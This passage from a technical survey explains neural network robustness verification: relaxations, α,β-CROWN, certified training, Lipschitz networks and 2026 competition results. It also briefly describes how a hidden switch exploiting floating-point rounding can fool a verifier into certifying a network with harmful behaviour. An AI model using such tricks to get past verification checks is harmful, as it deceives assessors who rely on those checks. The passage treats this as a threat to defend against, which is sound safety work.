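Once every unstable neuron has been split, each subproblem is a linear program, so the method is complete if its bounds are exact at that point. The search may have to split every unstable neuron, and each additional split can double the number of subproblems. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers recompute their bounds after every split to slow this growth. A tighter bound on one neuron can make others stable, so they no longer need to be split.

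Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built, limits splitting in another way. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for solving linear programs. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every variable and at first allows some neurons to violate the rule y = max(0, z). It then repairs these neurons one at a time, and splits a neuron only if repeated repairs fail. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Reluplex too can be described as a form of branch and bound. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, Reluplex could ignore many neurons, and it proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

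### The convex barrier

Splitting multiplies the work, so researchers first tried to make the relaxations tighter. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved a limit to this approach in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that a large family of existing methods, including bound propagation and several that had looked quite different, all approximate the same problem. None of them can give a better bound than enclosing each neuron in the smallest possible convex shape (a shape without dents), which for a ReLU is the triangle. In the example, no choice of slopes can give a better bound than −0.25.

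Salman and colleagues computed the limit to find out whether it mattered in practice. They used a cluster of 1,000 machines to solve a linear program for every neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives some of their results for handwritten digits, on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The column "Certain failures" lists the share of digits that the network got wrong or for which the exact method found an adversarial example. The other columns list the share that each method could not prove safe.

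| Training and ℓ∞ limit | Certain failures | Unproved: mixed-integer, one-hour limit | Unproved: best triangle relaxation | Unproved: fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Designed for provability, 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the PGD-trained network, the extra computation reduced the unproved share only from 71.3% to 61.6%, while the exact method had already reduced it to 34.4%. Even the fast relaxation came close to the exact figure for the network trained with such proofs in mind, so the barrier matters much less if the maker plans for verification from the start.

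The loss comes from relaxing each neuron separately, as a function of its sum z alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also relaxes one neuron at a time, but over all the inputs that make up its sum, and its fast algorithm beats the best triangle bound. That wouldn't help in the example, where each neuron has only one input. Relaxing the two neurons together would help, because a joint relaxation preserves the fact that ReLU(2x) = 2ReLU(x). Then f = 0.25 + ReLU(x), and the bound is 0.25.

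The computation needed for joint relaxations grows quickly with the number of neurons. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extended the result for single neurons to a "universal convex barrier" that also limits methods that relax several neurons at once. Salman and colleagues had already suggested combining relaxation with branch and bound, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes that most modern verifiers now do so.

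### How α,β-CROWN works

The best-known of these verifiers is α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026. Its core method comes from *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which replaces the slow linear-program solver inside branch and bound with bound propagation.

The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program improves by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. In the example it would move α towards ¼. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time without making the proof unsound. The program also tunes separate slopes for the bounds l and u of neurons inside the network, which narrows the triangles. α,β-CROWN can therefore find tighter bounds than a linear-program verifier that fixes l and u in advance.

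The β stands for multipliers that bring the splits into the calculation. Ordinary bound propagation takes the minimum over the whole perturbation set, even in a subproblem that covers only part of it. Take the active side of the example, where x ≥ 0, and suppose the slope for ReLU(2x) is 1. The lower line is then 0.25 + x. Its minimum over the full range is −0.75, at x = −1, which does not belong to this subproblem at all. To correct this, the program subtracts βx, where β is zero or more. Wherever x ≥ 0, subtracting βx can only lower the line, so the bound remains valid for the subproblem. Its minimum over the full range becomes

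0.25 − |1 − β|,

and with β = 1 this is 0.25. In so small a case a slope of ½ would have worked as well, but in a deep network changing the slopes can't always make up for a missing constraint. The program adjusts α and β together.

The multipliers also make the method complete. After many splits, some subproblems have contradictory constraints, such as x ≥ 0 and 2x < 0. No input satisfies both, so the program should discard the subproblem. Bound propagation without β can't detect the contradiction, so earlier verifiers had to call a linear-program solver. With β, the lower bound of a contradictory subproblem can rise without limit, which shows that the subproblem is empty.

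Bound propagation mainly uses the same matrix operations as running a network, so it suits graphics processors, which can each handle many subproblems at once. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programs, testing both on 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network with a one-hour limit per property. The earlier verifier explored 1,021 branches per property on average, took 2,368 seconds, and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. The new one explored 208,018 branches in 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%. It took about 0.6 milliseconds per branch instead of 2.3 seconds, although part of the difference comes from the hardware.

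The choice of neuron to split matters too. With a simpler rule, the new method needed 509,609 branches and 226 seconds on the same properties. The better rule picks a few promising neurons, tests a split on each using quick bounds, and keeps the split that improves the bound most.

Splitting also gets past the convex barrier in practice. On one small convolutional network for handwritten digits, plain bound propagation proved 15.8% of 1,000 images robust, the strongest multi-neuron relaxation proved 59.8%, and the splitting method of Wang and colleagues proved 72.7%. Attacks showed that no method could prove more than 73.2%. On a fully connected network with layers of 100 neurons, the splitting method fell further short of the upper limit set by attacks, proving 69.9% out of a possible 84.2%.

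Since 2021, the program has gained cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove impossible combinations of neuron states, and branching for activation functions other than ReLU (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). For smaller networks, it can also pass its tightened bounds to a mixed-integer solver. Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, cuts away parts of a subproblem that the bounds have already ruled out. Kaulen and colleagues report that it reduced problem size and running time by more than half in proofs that a neural controller keeps a system stable. When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input range instead of the neurons (*Closing the Loop*, 2026).

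Other researchers try to visit fewer subproblems. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the lower bound nearly always rises from one split to the next. Their program therefore splits several neurons at once and searches backwards for the point where the bound turned positive. This reduced average running time by 17 to 30%. The bound occasionally falls after a split, because α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes in each subproblem and may end up with worse ones. In the five networks they tested, this happened in at most 3.4% of the steps from a problem to its subproblem.

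None of these improvements removes the exponential worst case, so every practical run has a time limit. If the verifier reaches the limit before finishing, the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is still a valid lower bound on f, but if that bound is negative, the verifier can only report "unknown".

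## Training networks so that proofs succeed

Whether a verifier finds a proof or returns "unknown" depends largely on how the network was trained. Researchers make networks easier to verify by putting the verifier's bounds into the training loss, or by building the network from layers that cannot magnify a change to the input.

### Why most networks resist proof

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds by a centre μ and a radius r for each value in the network. A layer that computes Wx + b turns them into

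μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with all its minus signs removed. Positive and negative weights can cancel in the centre, but nothing cancels in the radius. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1. The radius then grows tenfold with every layer, and after three layers a pixel limit of 2/255 has become almost 8, apart from whatever the ReLUs cut off. An interval that wide nearly always contains zero, so most neurons are unstable and the verifier has to relax or split them.

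Ordinary training does nothing to limit this growth, and adversarial training does little. Training with PGD lowers the loss at the points PGD finds, but the bounds can stay wide. On Salman and colleagues' PGD-trained digit network, even the exact method left many digits undecided.

### Training on the bound

Certified training keeps the min-max formula of adversarial training but replaces the attack with a bound. For a picture with label y, the program computes a lower bound zᵢ on the lead of the correct class over each rival class i, valid for the whole perturbation set. It then calculates the loss as if those bounds were the network's real leads. With cross-entropy, this gives

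L_ver = log(1 + Σ e^(−zᵢ)), summed over the rivals.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that PGD can underestimate the worst-case loss, while L_ver can only overestimate it. L_ver is about 0.37 if all nine bounds are 3, and about 5.2 if they are all −3. Any value below log 2 (about 0.69) proves the picture safe, just as an exact worst-case loss below log 2 would.

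The program has to recompute the bounds at every training step, so they must be quick to compute. Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds in 2018. To keep training stable, they raised ε to its final value over hundreds of epochs and gradually moved the weight from the ordinary loss to the verified one:

κ · L(clean picture) + (1 − κ) · L_ver, with κ falling from 1 to 0.

Later researchers shortened this schedule with better starting weights and an extra penalty term.

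### Why looser bounds train better

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that networks trained with interval bounds, the loosest of all, beat those trained with DeepPoly in both standard and certified accuracy. It describes this as a "paradox", since tighter bounds overestimate the danger less and so should train better networks.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) explains this by two other properties of a bound, its continuity and its sensitivity to small changes in the weights. The one-input network used earlier to compare verifiers shows the problem. DeepPoly gives the lower line of an unstable neuron a slope of 1 if u is larger than −l, and a slope of 0 otherwise. For ReLU(2x), u equals −l. Adding 0.01 to that neuron's sum makes the slope 1 and the bound −1.74, while subtracting 0.01 makes the slope 0 and the bound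 −0.75. The interval bound is −0.75 in both cases. Gradient descent works badly on a loss with jumps like DeepPoly's.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing* averages the loss over random noise to even out its jumps, so that training can use tighter relaxations. Most of the best methods keep interval bounds but deliberately make them unsound during training. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

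### Blending the attack and the bound

A method called SABR first runs PGD, then computes interval bounds on a small box around the point it finds, rather than on the whole perturbation set. MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), computes both losses and mixes them:

L = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv,

where L_adv is the loss on the attacked picture. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training and setting it to 1 gives interval training. If the attack loss is 0.3 and the verified loss is 5, then α = 0.1 gives 0.77. The bound still pulls the weights towards provability, but it no longer swamps everything else the network has to learn.

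It is less clear how much these blends have improved on the 2018 method. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods automatically, with 300 trials for each method and benchmark, and compared the range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP performed best at small limits. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods performed about equally, and plain interval training was among the best choices when standard accuracy was the priority. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger limits has stalled.

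One study found that researchers working on certified training commonly tune their settings on the test pictures. When the settings were tuned on separate pictures instead, every method scored worse on the test. Published figures for certified training are therefore somewhat too high, and an assessor should measure certified accuracy on pictures the maker has never used.

### The price in accuracy

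Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks trained with MTL-IBP. CNN-7, the usual design in this field, is a convolutional network with seven layers.

| Data and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
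| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. The CNN-7 certified at 8/255 gets 57.19% right, so it makes about nine times as many mistakes even without an attack. The record network adversarially trained for the same limit gets 93.6%, but without a proof of robustness. A buyer who requires proof at 8/255 therefore gives up more than a third of the accuracy on unaltered pictures.

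A better verifier would improve this result only slightly. At 8/255, the verifier used ran out of time on only 1.3% of the pictures, so the CNN-7 could not score above 37% even if all of those turned out to be safe. The loss of accuracy comes from the training. It is smaller at 2/255, but attackers in most published tests may change each pixel value by four times as much.

### Networks with a limited slope

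The other approach controls how fast the scores can change. A function F is L-Lipschitz if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

If L is 1, moving the input by some distance moves the list of class scores by no more than that distance. Let M be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = M / (L√2)

can alter the answer. The √2 is there because the attacker does best by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up at once. If the score list moves a distance d, the gap can close by at most √2·d. With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the radius is 0.6/√2, or 0.42.

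Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that computing this radius takes a single forward pass and no outside verifier. It also has no sampling error, unlike Cohen and colleagues' radius from randomised smoothing. The two are related, because once the vote shares are converted with Φ⁻¹, the smoothing radius is also a gap between two scores divided by a limit on how fast that gap can change, in this case 2/σ.

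A large gap does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but its gap disappeared within a distance of about 0.07 from the picture. The Lipschitz network's prediction was guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.24.

Networks made of standard layers have a finite L, unless they contain attention layers. The easy way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. For a linear layer, that constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most it can stretch any input. Ten layers that each stretch by up to 2 give a bound of 1,024 and a radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore keep every layer's constant at 1, usually with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.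 A layer that shrank its input would also keep the bound low, but it would shrink the gap between scores too.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep a matrix W orthogonal:

- The loss can include a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. Training then gets close to orthogonality but need not reach it.
- The program can learn a free matrix θ and compute W from it by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ).
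- The optimiser can move W only along the curved surface that the orthogonal matrices form.

The training loss must also push the gap beyond √2·ε, or the network's guarantees will be valid but have radii close to zero. The maker must also calculate L correctly. The common power method approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. An assessor should ask for a method that approaches it from above.

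### Scaling Lipschitz networks

Until recently these networks were small and did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* scaled them to between one and two billion parameters by using the third technique and dropping convolutions. It proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The design therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

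On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt model has 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). A version trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. The previous best certified accuracy at radius 1 was 14.2%, excluding methods with only a statistical guarantee. The smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues, which has such a guarantee, reached 54.3%. Size alone added little at the smaller radius, where BRONet, a 2025 model with 86 million parameters, had already reached 40.7%. BRONet did so with the help of generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

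The CIFAR-10 results are better. With generated pictures in its training data, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters has 92.7% standard accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. That guarantee also covers any change of up to 1.95/255 per pixel value (the radius divided by √3,072). The CNN-7 trained with MTL-IBP has 66.04% certified accuracy at almost the same pixel limit, but its standard accuracy is nine points lower. The comparison is rough because the LipNeXt model is much larger and was trained on more data, but a maker who cares most about accuracy on unaltered pictures might prefer LipNeXt.

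More training data may not raise certified accuracy much further. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points, so steady gains need exponentially more images.

Other recent work tries to bound L for the network as a whole, which is more accurate than multiplying the bounds for each layer but requires solving very large optimisation problems. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) replaces the full constraint with smaller ones on random low-dimensional projections, and reports better Lipschitz bounds with competitive accuracy on data up to ImageNet. A constraint that holds on some projections may not hold in every direction, so a guarantee for the finished network needs a bound that covers all of them. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates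 for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends Lipschitz networks to labelling every pixel of an image, with one training setting that controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

A transformer's attention layer multiplies its input by itself, so its slope can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does. Researchers have built Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guaranteed radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

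### Is there a ceiling?

Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that no training method can push certified accuracy beyond a limit set by the data. The limit comes from the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. It is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class, as with a blurred picture that could show a cat or a dog. Robustness also requires every picture to share its label with its whole perturbation set. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each class over the surrounding perturbation sets, and prove that this can increase the overlap between classes but never reduce it.

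Suppose a single input takes values spread evenly from −1 to 1, with class A below 0 and class B above, and an attacker can shift any value by up to 0.1. A classifier that splits the range at 0 makes no ordinary errors, but the attacker can push any value within 0.1 of the split across it. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 90%, and moving the split doesn't help. If a gap wider than 0.2 separated the classes, robust accuracy could reach 100%.

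For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49%. The best certified accuracy they knew of was 62.84%, and the 66.04% in the table above is only a point and a half below the ceiling. The ceiling depends on how much the classes really overlap, so a result just below it doesn't necessarily confirm it. Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error of their two picture collections at only 3 to 5%, so the spreading accounts for most of the third of accuracy that the ceiling rules out. To calculate the ceiling, they needed the probability of every possible picture, which nobody knows. They estimated it by placing a smooth bump around each known picture and adding up the bumps. With 3,072 dimensions and a few thousand pictures per class, the estimate is likely to depend heavily on the width of the bumps, and wide bumps add overlap between the classes.

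The theory's calculated ceiling is close to what training achieves when the data distribution is known. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the ceiling was 85.72% and a certifiably trained network reached 84.24%.

There is reason to doubt the figure for photographs. Other researchers have argued that the classes in real collections are well separated, which would mean that a perfectly robust classifier exists, as it does for the range with a gap. Zhang and Sun reply that cameras and compression lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures they relabelled. But disagreement over unaltered pictures is part of the ordinary Bayes error, which is small.

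The other reason comes from adversarial training. The ceiling is supposed to hold for every classifier and to fall as the perturbation limit grows, yet the record network keeps 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Both figures can be right only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for about 8% of pictures. That is possible, since 75.3% is an upper bound, but it would be a lot to miss on a much-studied model. The 67.49% is better read as an estimate under strong assumptions than as a proven ceiling for CIFAR-10.

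The ceiling also depends on the requirement that no allowed change alter the answer. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) relaxes this requirement by letting a small share of the changes alter the answer. Class overlap then limits accuracy only as much as it would under strict robustness within a much smaller perturbation set, so higher accuracy is possible. Such a standard might suit random sensor noise, but an attacker would look for the changes that still alter the answer.

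## How large a network can be verified, and whether the verdict can be trusted

Certified accuracy depends on how many cases the verifier settles within its time limit and on whether its code is correct. The best evidence on both comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where research teams have run their tools on shared problems every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and eleven teams entered thirteen tools in 2026.

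### The 2026 competition

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances, grouped into 24 benchmarks. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which averaged 141 seconds per instance. The organisers ran all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and most teams chose one with a single graphics card.

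A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown". A wrong answer costs 150 points. On each benchmark the best tool's total becomes 100 and the others are scaled to match, so a perfect score is 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
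|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
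| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94%. More than a third of its answers were counterexamples, which are much easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a PGD attack and then tries bound propagation without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

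Vibecheck came second, 65 points behind. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines most of the known techniques with a fast branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. It beat several tools that research groups have developed for years. An assessor can now have a second verifier written quickly to check the first, although two tools built on the same techniques may contain the same mistakes.

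### What the instances look like

Nearly a third of the instances involve small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, so a 94% success rate does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks in use. The table shows the range of the other instances.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
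| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign networks with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

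In most of the image instances, the tool must determine whether one picture keeps its label under a very small change. The limit for the vision transformers is 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10. One benchmark tests whether a robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The traffic-sign benchmark allows each pixel value to change by up to 15 steps, and no tool proved any of its properties. All 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples.

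A few benchmarks cover a network's whole working range instead of the surroundings of one input. In one, the verifier must determine whether a safety condition holds in every state of a control system, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances. But those systems have only two to six state variables, so a verifier can cut the whole range into small pieces, which nobody can do with 3,072 pixel values.

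Verifiers have improved a great deal on the collision-avoidance networks. When Katz and colleagues first studied them, some properties took days and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 instances within the 116-second limit for each.

### Why parameter count misleads

In the table, all 32 instances on lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters were solvable, while the winner failed on more than a third of the instances for vision transformers a thousandth of that size. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. VGG-16 is larger still, but some of its 18 specifications let the attacker change only one pixel. A change that small leaves most neurons stable, so the verifier has few neurons to split.

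The success rates don't isolate the effect of size either. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks leave out pictures that a quick method could already prove safe, which makes them harder than a random sample.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, considered parameter count as a measure of difficulty and dropped it because it could not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones. One of their constructions shows how a huge network can be easy. For an input x that may vary between a and b, its first layer computes

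t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t throughout that range. Everything after this layer receives a constant, so the answer cannot change however many layers follow. Four of the five verifiers they tested proved all five such instances, with up to 50 further layers, in about four to six seconds on average.

Another construction makes small networks hard. It uses pairs of neurons whose weighted sums are

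γ + w·(x − x₀) and γ − w·(x − x₀), with γ > 0.

The two sums always add up to 2γ, so at least one neuron in each pair outputs γ or more. The network takes the larger output from each pair, uses the smallest of these as the correct class's score, and scores every other class zero. The correct class therefore always wins by at least γ. But a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately allows both neurons in a pair to be zero at once, and has to split neurons to rule that out. The difficulty of an instance also depends on the verifier. On 14 such networks with at most 128 pairs, PyRAT proved every instance, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six, Marabou two and nnenum none.

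Troxell and colleagues instead describe an instance by five estimates:

- how close the correct class comes to losing;
- how loose the interval bounds are;
- what share of the neurons is unstable;
- how many different linear pieces the perturbation set contains;
- how many input directions affect the result.

A requirement that named only a maximum network size would miss all of these.

### When the time runs out

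Even the best verifier sometimes runs out of time on networks trained for provability. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the six certifiably trained networks described in the previous section, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, and 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. Those were only 5% of the queries, but they alone used about 35 days of machine time.

Timeouts reached 14.3% for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one, which has the higher certified accuracy. If every picture that timed out were safe, the wide network would instead score higher, at 74.6% against 72.6%. A buyer comparing two products by certified accuracy should therefore also ask for the share of timeouts.

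In the worst case, ten times the computing time allows only three more levels of splitting. For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen picked 60 of these queries, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, with an average of six minutes for each. Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt avoid this search.

### Wrong answers, and answers nobody can check

The failures in the last column of the results table include both wrong verdicts and counterexamples that were missing or did not work. Agate's 955 failures came largely from a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it had found. NeuralSAT had 86 of its 94 failures on the sentence classifiers, where it scored zero despite settling 89% of the instances. α,β-CROWN's one failure was on a benchmark that its own team had designed to expose wrong verdicts.

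These counts are a minimum. When two tools disagree, the tool reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If no tool produces one, every answer of "proved" earns full points, even if the tool has proved nothing. SobolBox, for example, does not attempt a proof. It samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet 204 of them counted as proofs. Under these rules, guessing "proved" gains points on average whenever the chance of being refuted is below one in sixteen.

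ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's results may be correct, but it proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 networks, against 127 for α,β-CROWN, so an error in its handling of transformers is a serious possibility. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed nearly all pictures with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's 200 answers also set the top score on this benchmark, which lowered every other tool's score.

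A verifier can also go wrong by misreading the specification it is meant to check. The old version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, had no precisely defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. All benchmarks in the main track are now available in this version.

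### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer stores each value with limited precision, normally about seven significant digits, and rounds after every operation. The order of the operations can then change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 = 0, but 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) = 1,

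because the format has no room for 16,777,217 and rounds it down.

Suppose a network contains a hidden switch h that turns on harmful behaviour when h = 1, and the network passes h through the first of these sums. A verifier that adds the numbers in that order gets zero whether the switch is on or off, and may report that the harmful behaviour never occurs. If the installed software adds them in the other order, the switch works. Graphics processors and software libraries routinely use different orders for speed.

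*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) and *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and colleagues, 2021) describe attacks that use such errors against verifiers. Troxell and colleagues cite both among the works that found bugs and imprecisions in verifiers. An assessor who receives a network from its maker has to consider deliberate attacks of this kind as well as accidental errors.

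In networks that were not built to fool a verifier, rounding errors are usually tiny, but they matter when the margin between two classes is close to zero. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both could count as correct.

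Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run this input through a fixed version of a standard program and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that answered "proved" was wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against the other tools. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference program also rounds. A borderline case could come out differently on another machine.

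A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for it on ordinary processors but make no such claim for graphics processors, which the fastest verifiers depend on. The installed network also rounds, so an assessor could require proof that the correct class wins by more than the largest possible rounding error, not just by more than zero.

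### Tests with known answers

One way to find faulty verifiers is to give them problems whose answers are known in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 random logic puzzles into networks, using the kind of encoding that Katz and colleagues introduced for their hardness proof. Half the puzzles have a solution, so half the properties the tools have to check are false. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. CORA gave one wrong or unsupported answer and SuperSimple gave 14.

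SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that PGD and similar attacks tend to miss. In the benchmark's 60 instances, α,β-CROWN found 45 violations, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. NeuralSAT was also penalised for eight other answers. The organisers still score these benchmarks by comparing tools, but are considering using the known answers instead.

Troxell and colleagues generated 225 instances in which the network is robust by construction, and ran five verifiers on them for up to ten minutes each. Marabou wrongly reported five instances as not robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT returned no false results. Many of the errors occurred where the perturbation limit was just below the largest safe value. Some of the answers used to check the verifiers are not certain. For 31 instances they come from an optimisation solver, and such solvers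 normally round numbers too, while for 22 others they rest on a numerical search from 50 random starting points.

A false proof that a network is robust can put an unsafe product on the market, which is worse than the time a maker loses when a robust network is wrongly reported as not robust. Tests that use only robust networks cannot reveal false proofs. Troxell and colleagues therefore also built instances with a limit just above the safe value, and found a bug in a popular verifier, which they do not name. In one mode, the verifier checked the rival classes one by one but returned only the result for the last. If an attacker could turn a cat into a dog but not into a truck, and "truck" came last, the verifier reported the picture as safe. The developers have since fixed the bug.

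### Proofs that a small program can check

Testing a verifier can find bugs but cannot show that none remain. A stronger remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check, so the assessor needs to trust only the checker.

A counterexample needs no such record. To show that none exists, the verifier has to write down its whole case distinction as a tree. Take the earlier example f(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), where one split was enough, and suppose someone claims that f(x) ≤ 0 for some x. The written proof derives a contradiction on each side of the split:

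- If x ≥ 0, then f(x) = 0.25 + x. Adding the inequalities 0.25 + x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0 gives 0.25 ≤ 0, which is false.
- If x < 0, then f(x) = 0.25, and the claim again says that 0.25 ≤ 0.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x and that each sum is right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split or the inequalities. The checker can calculate with exact fractions, so rounding in the search doesn't affect the accuracy of the check.

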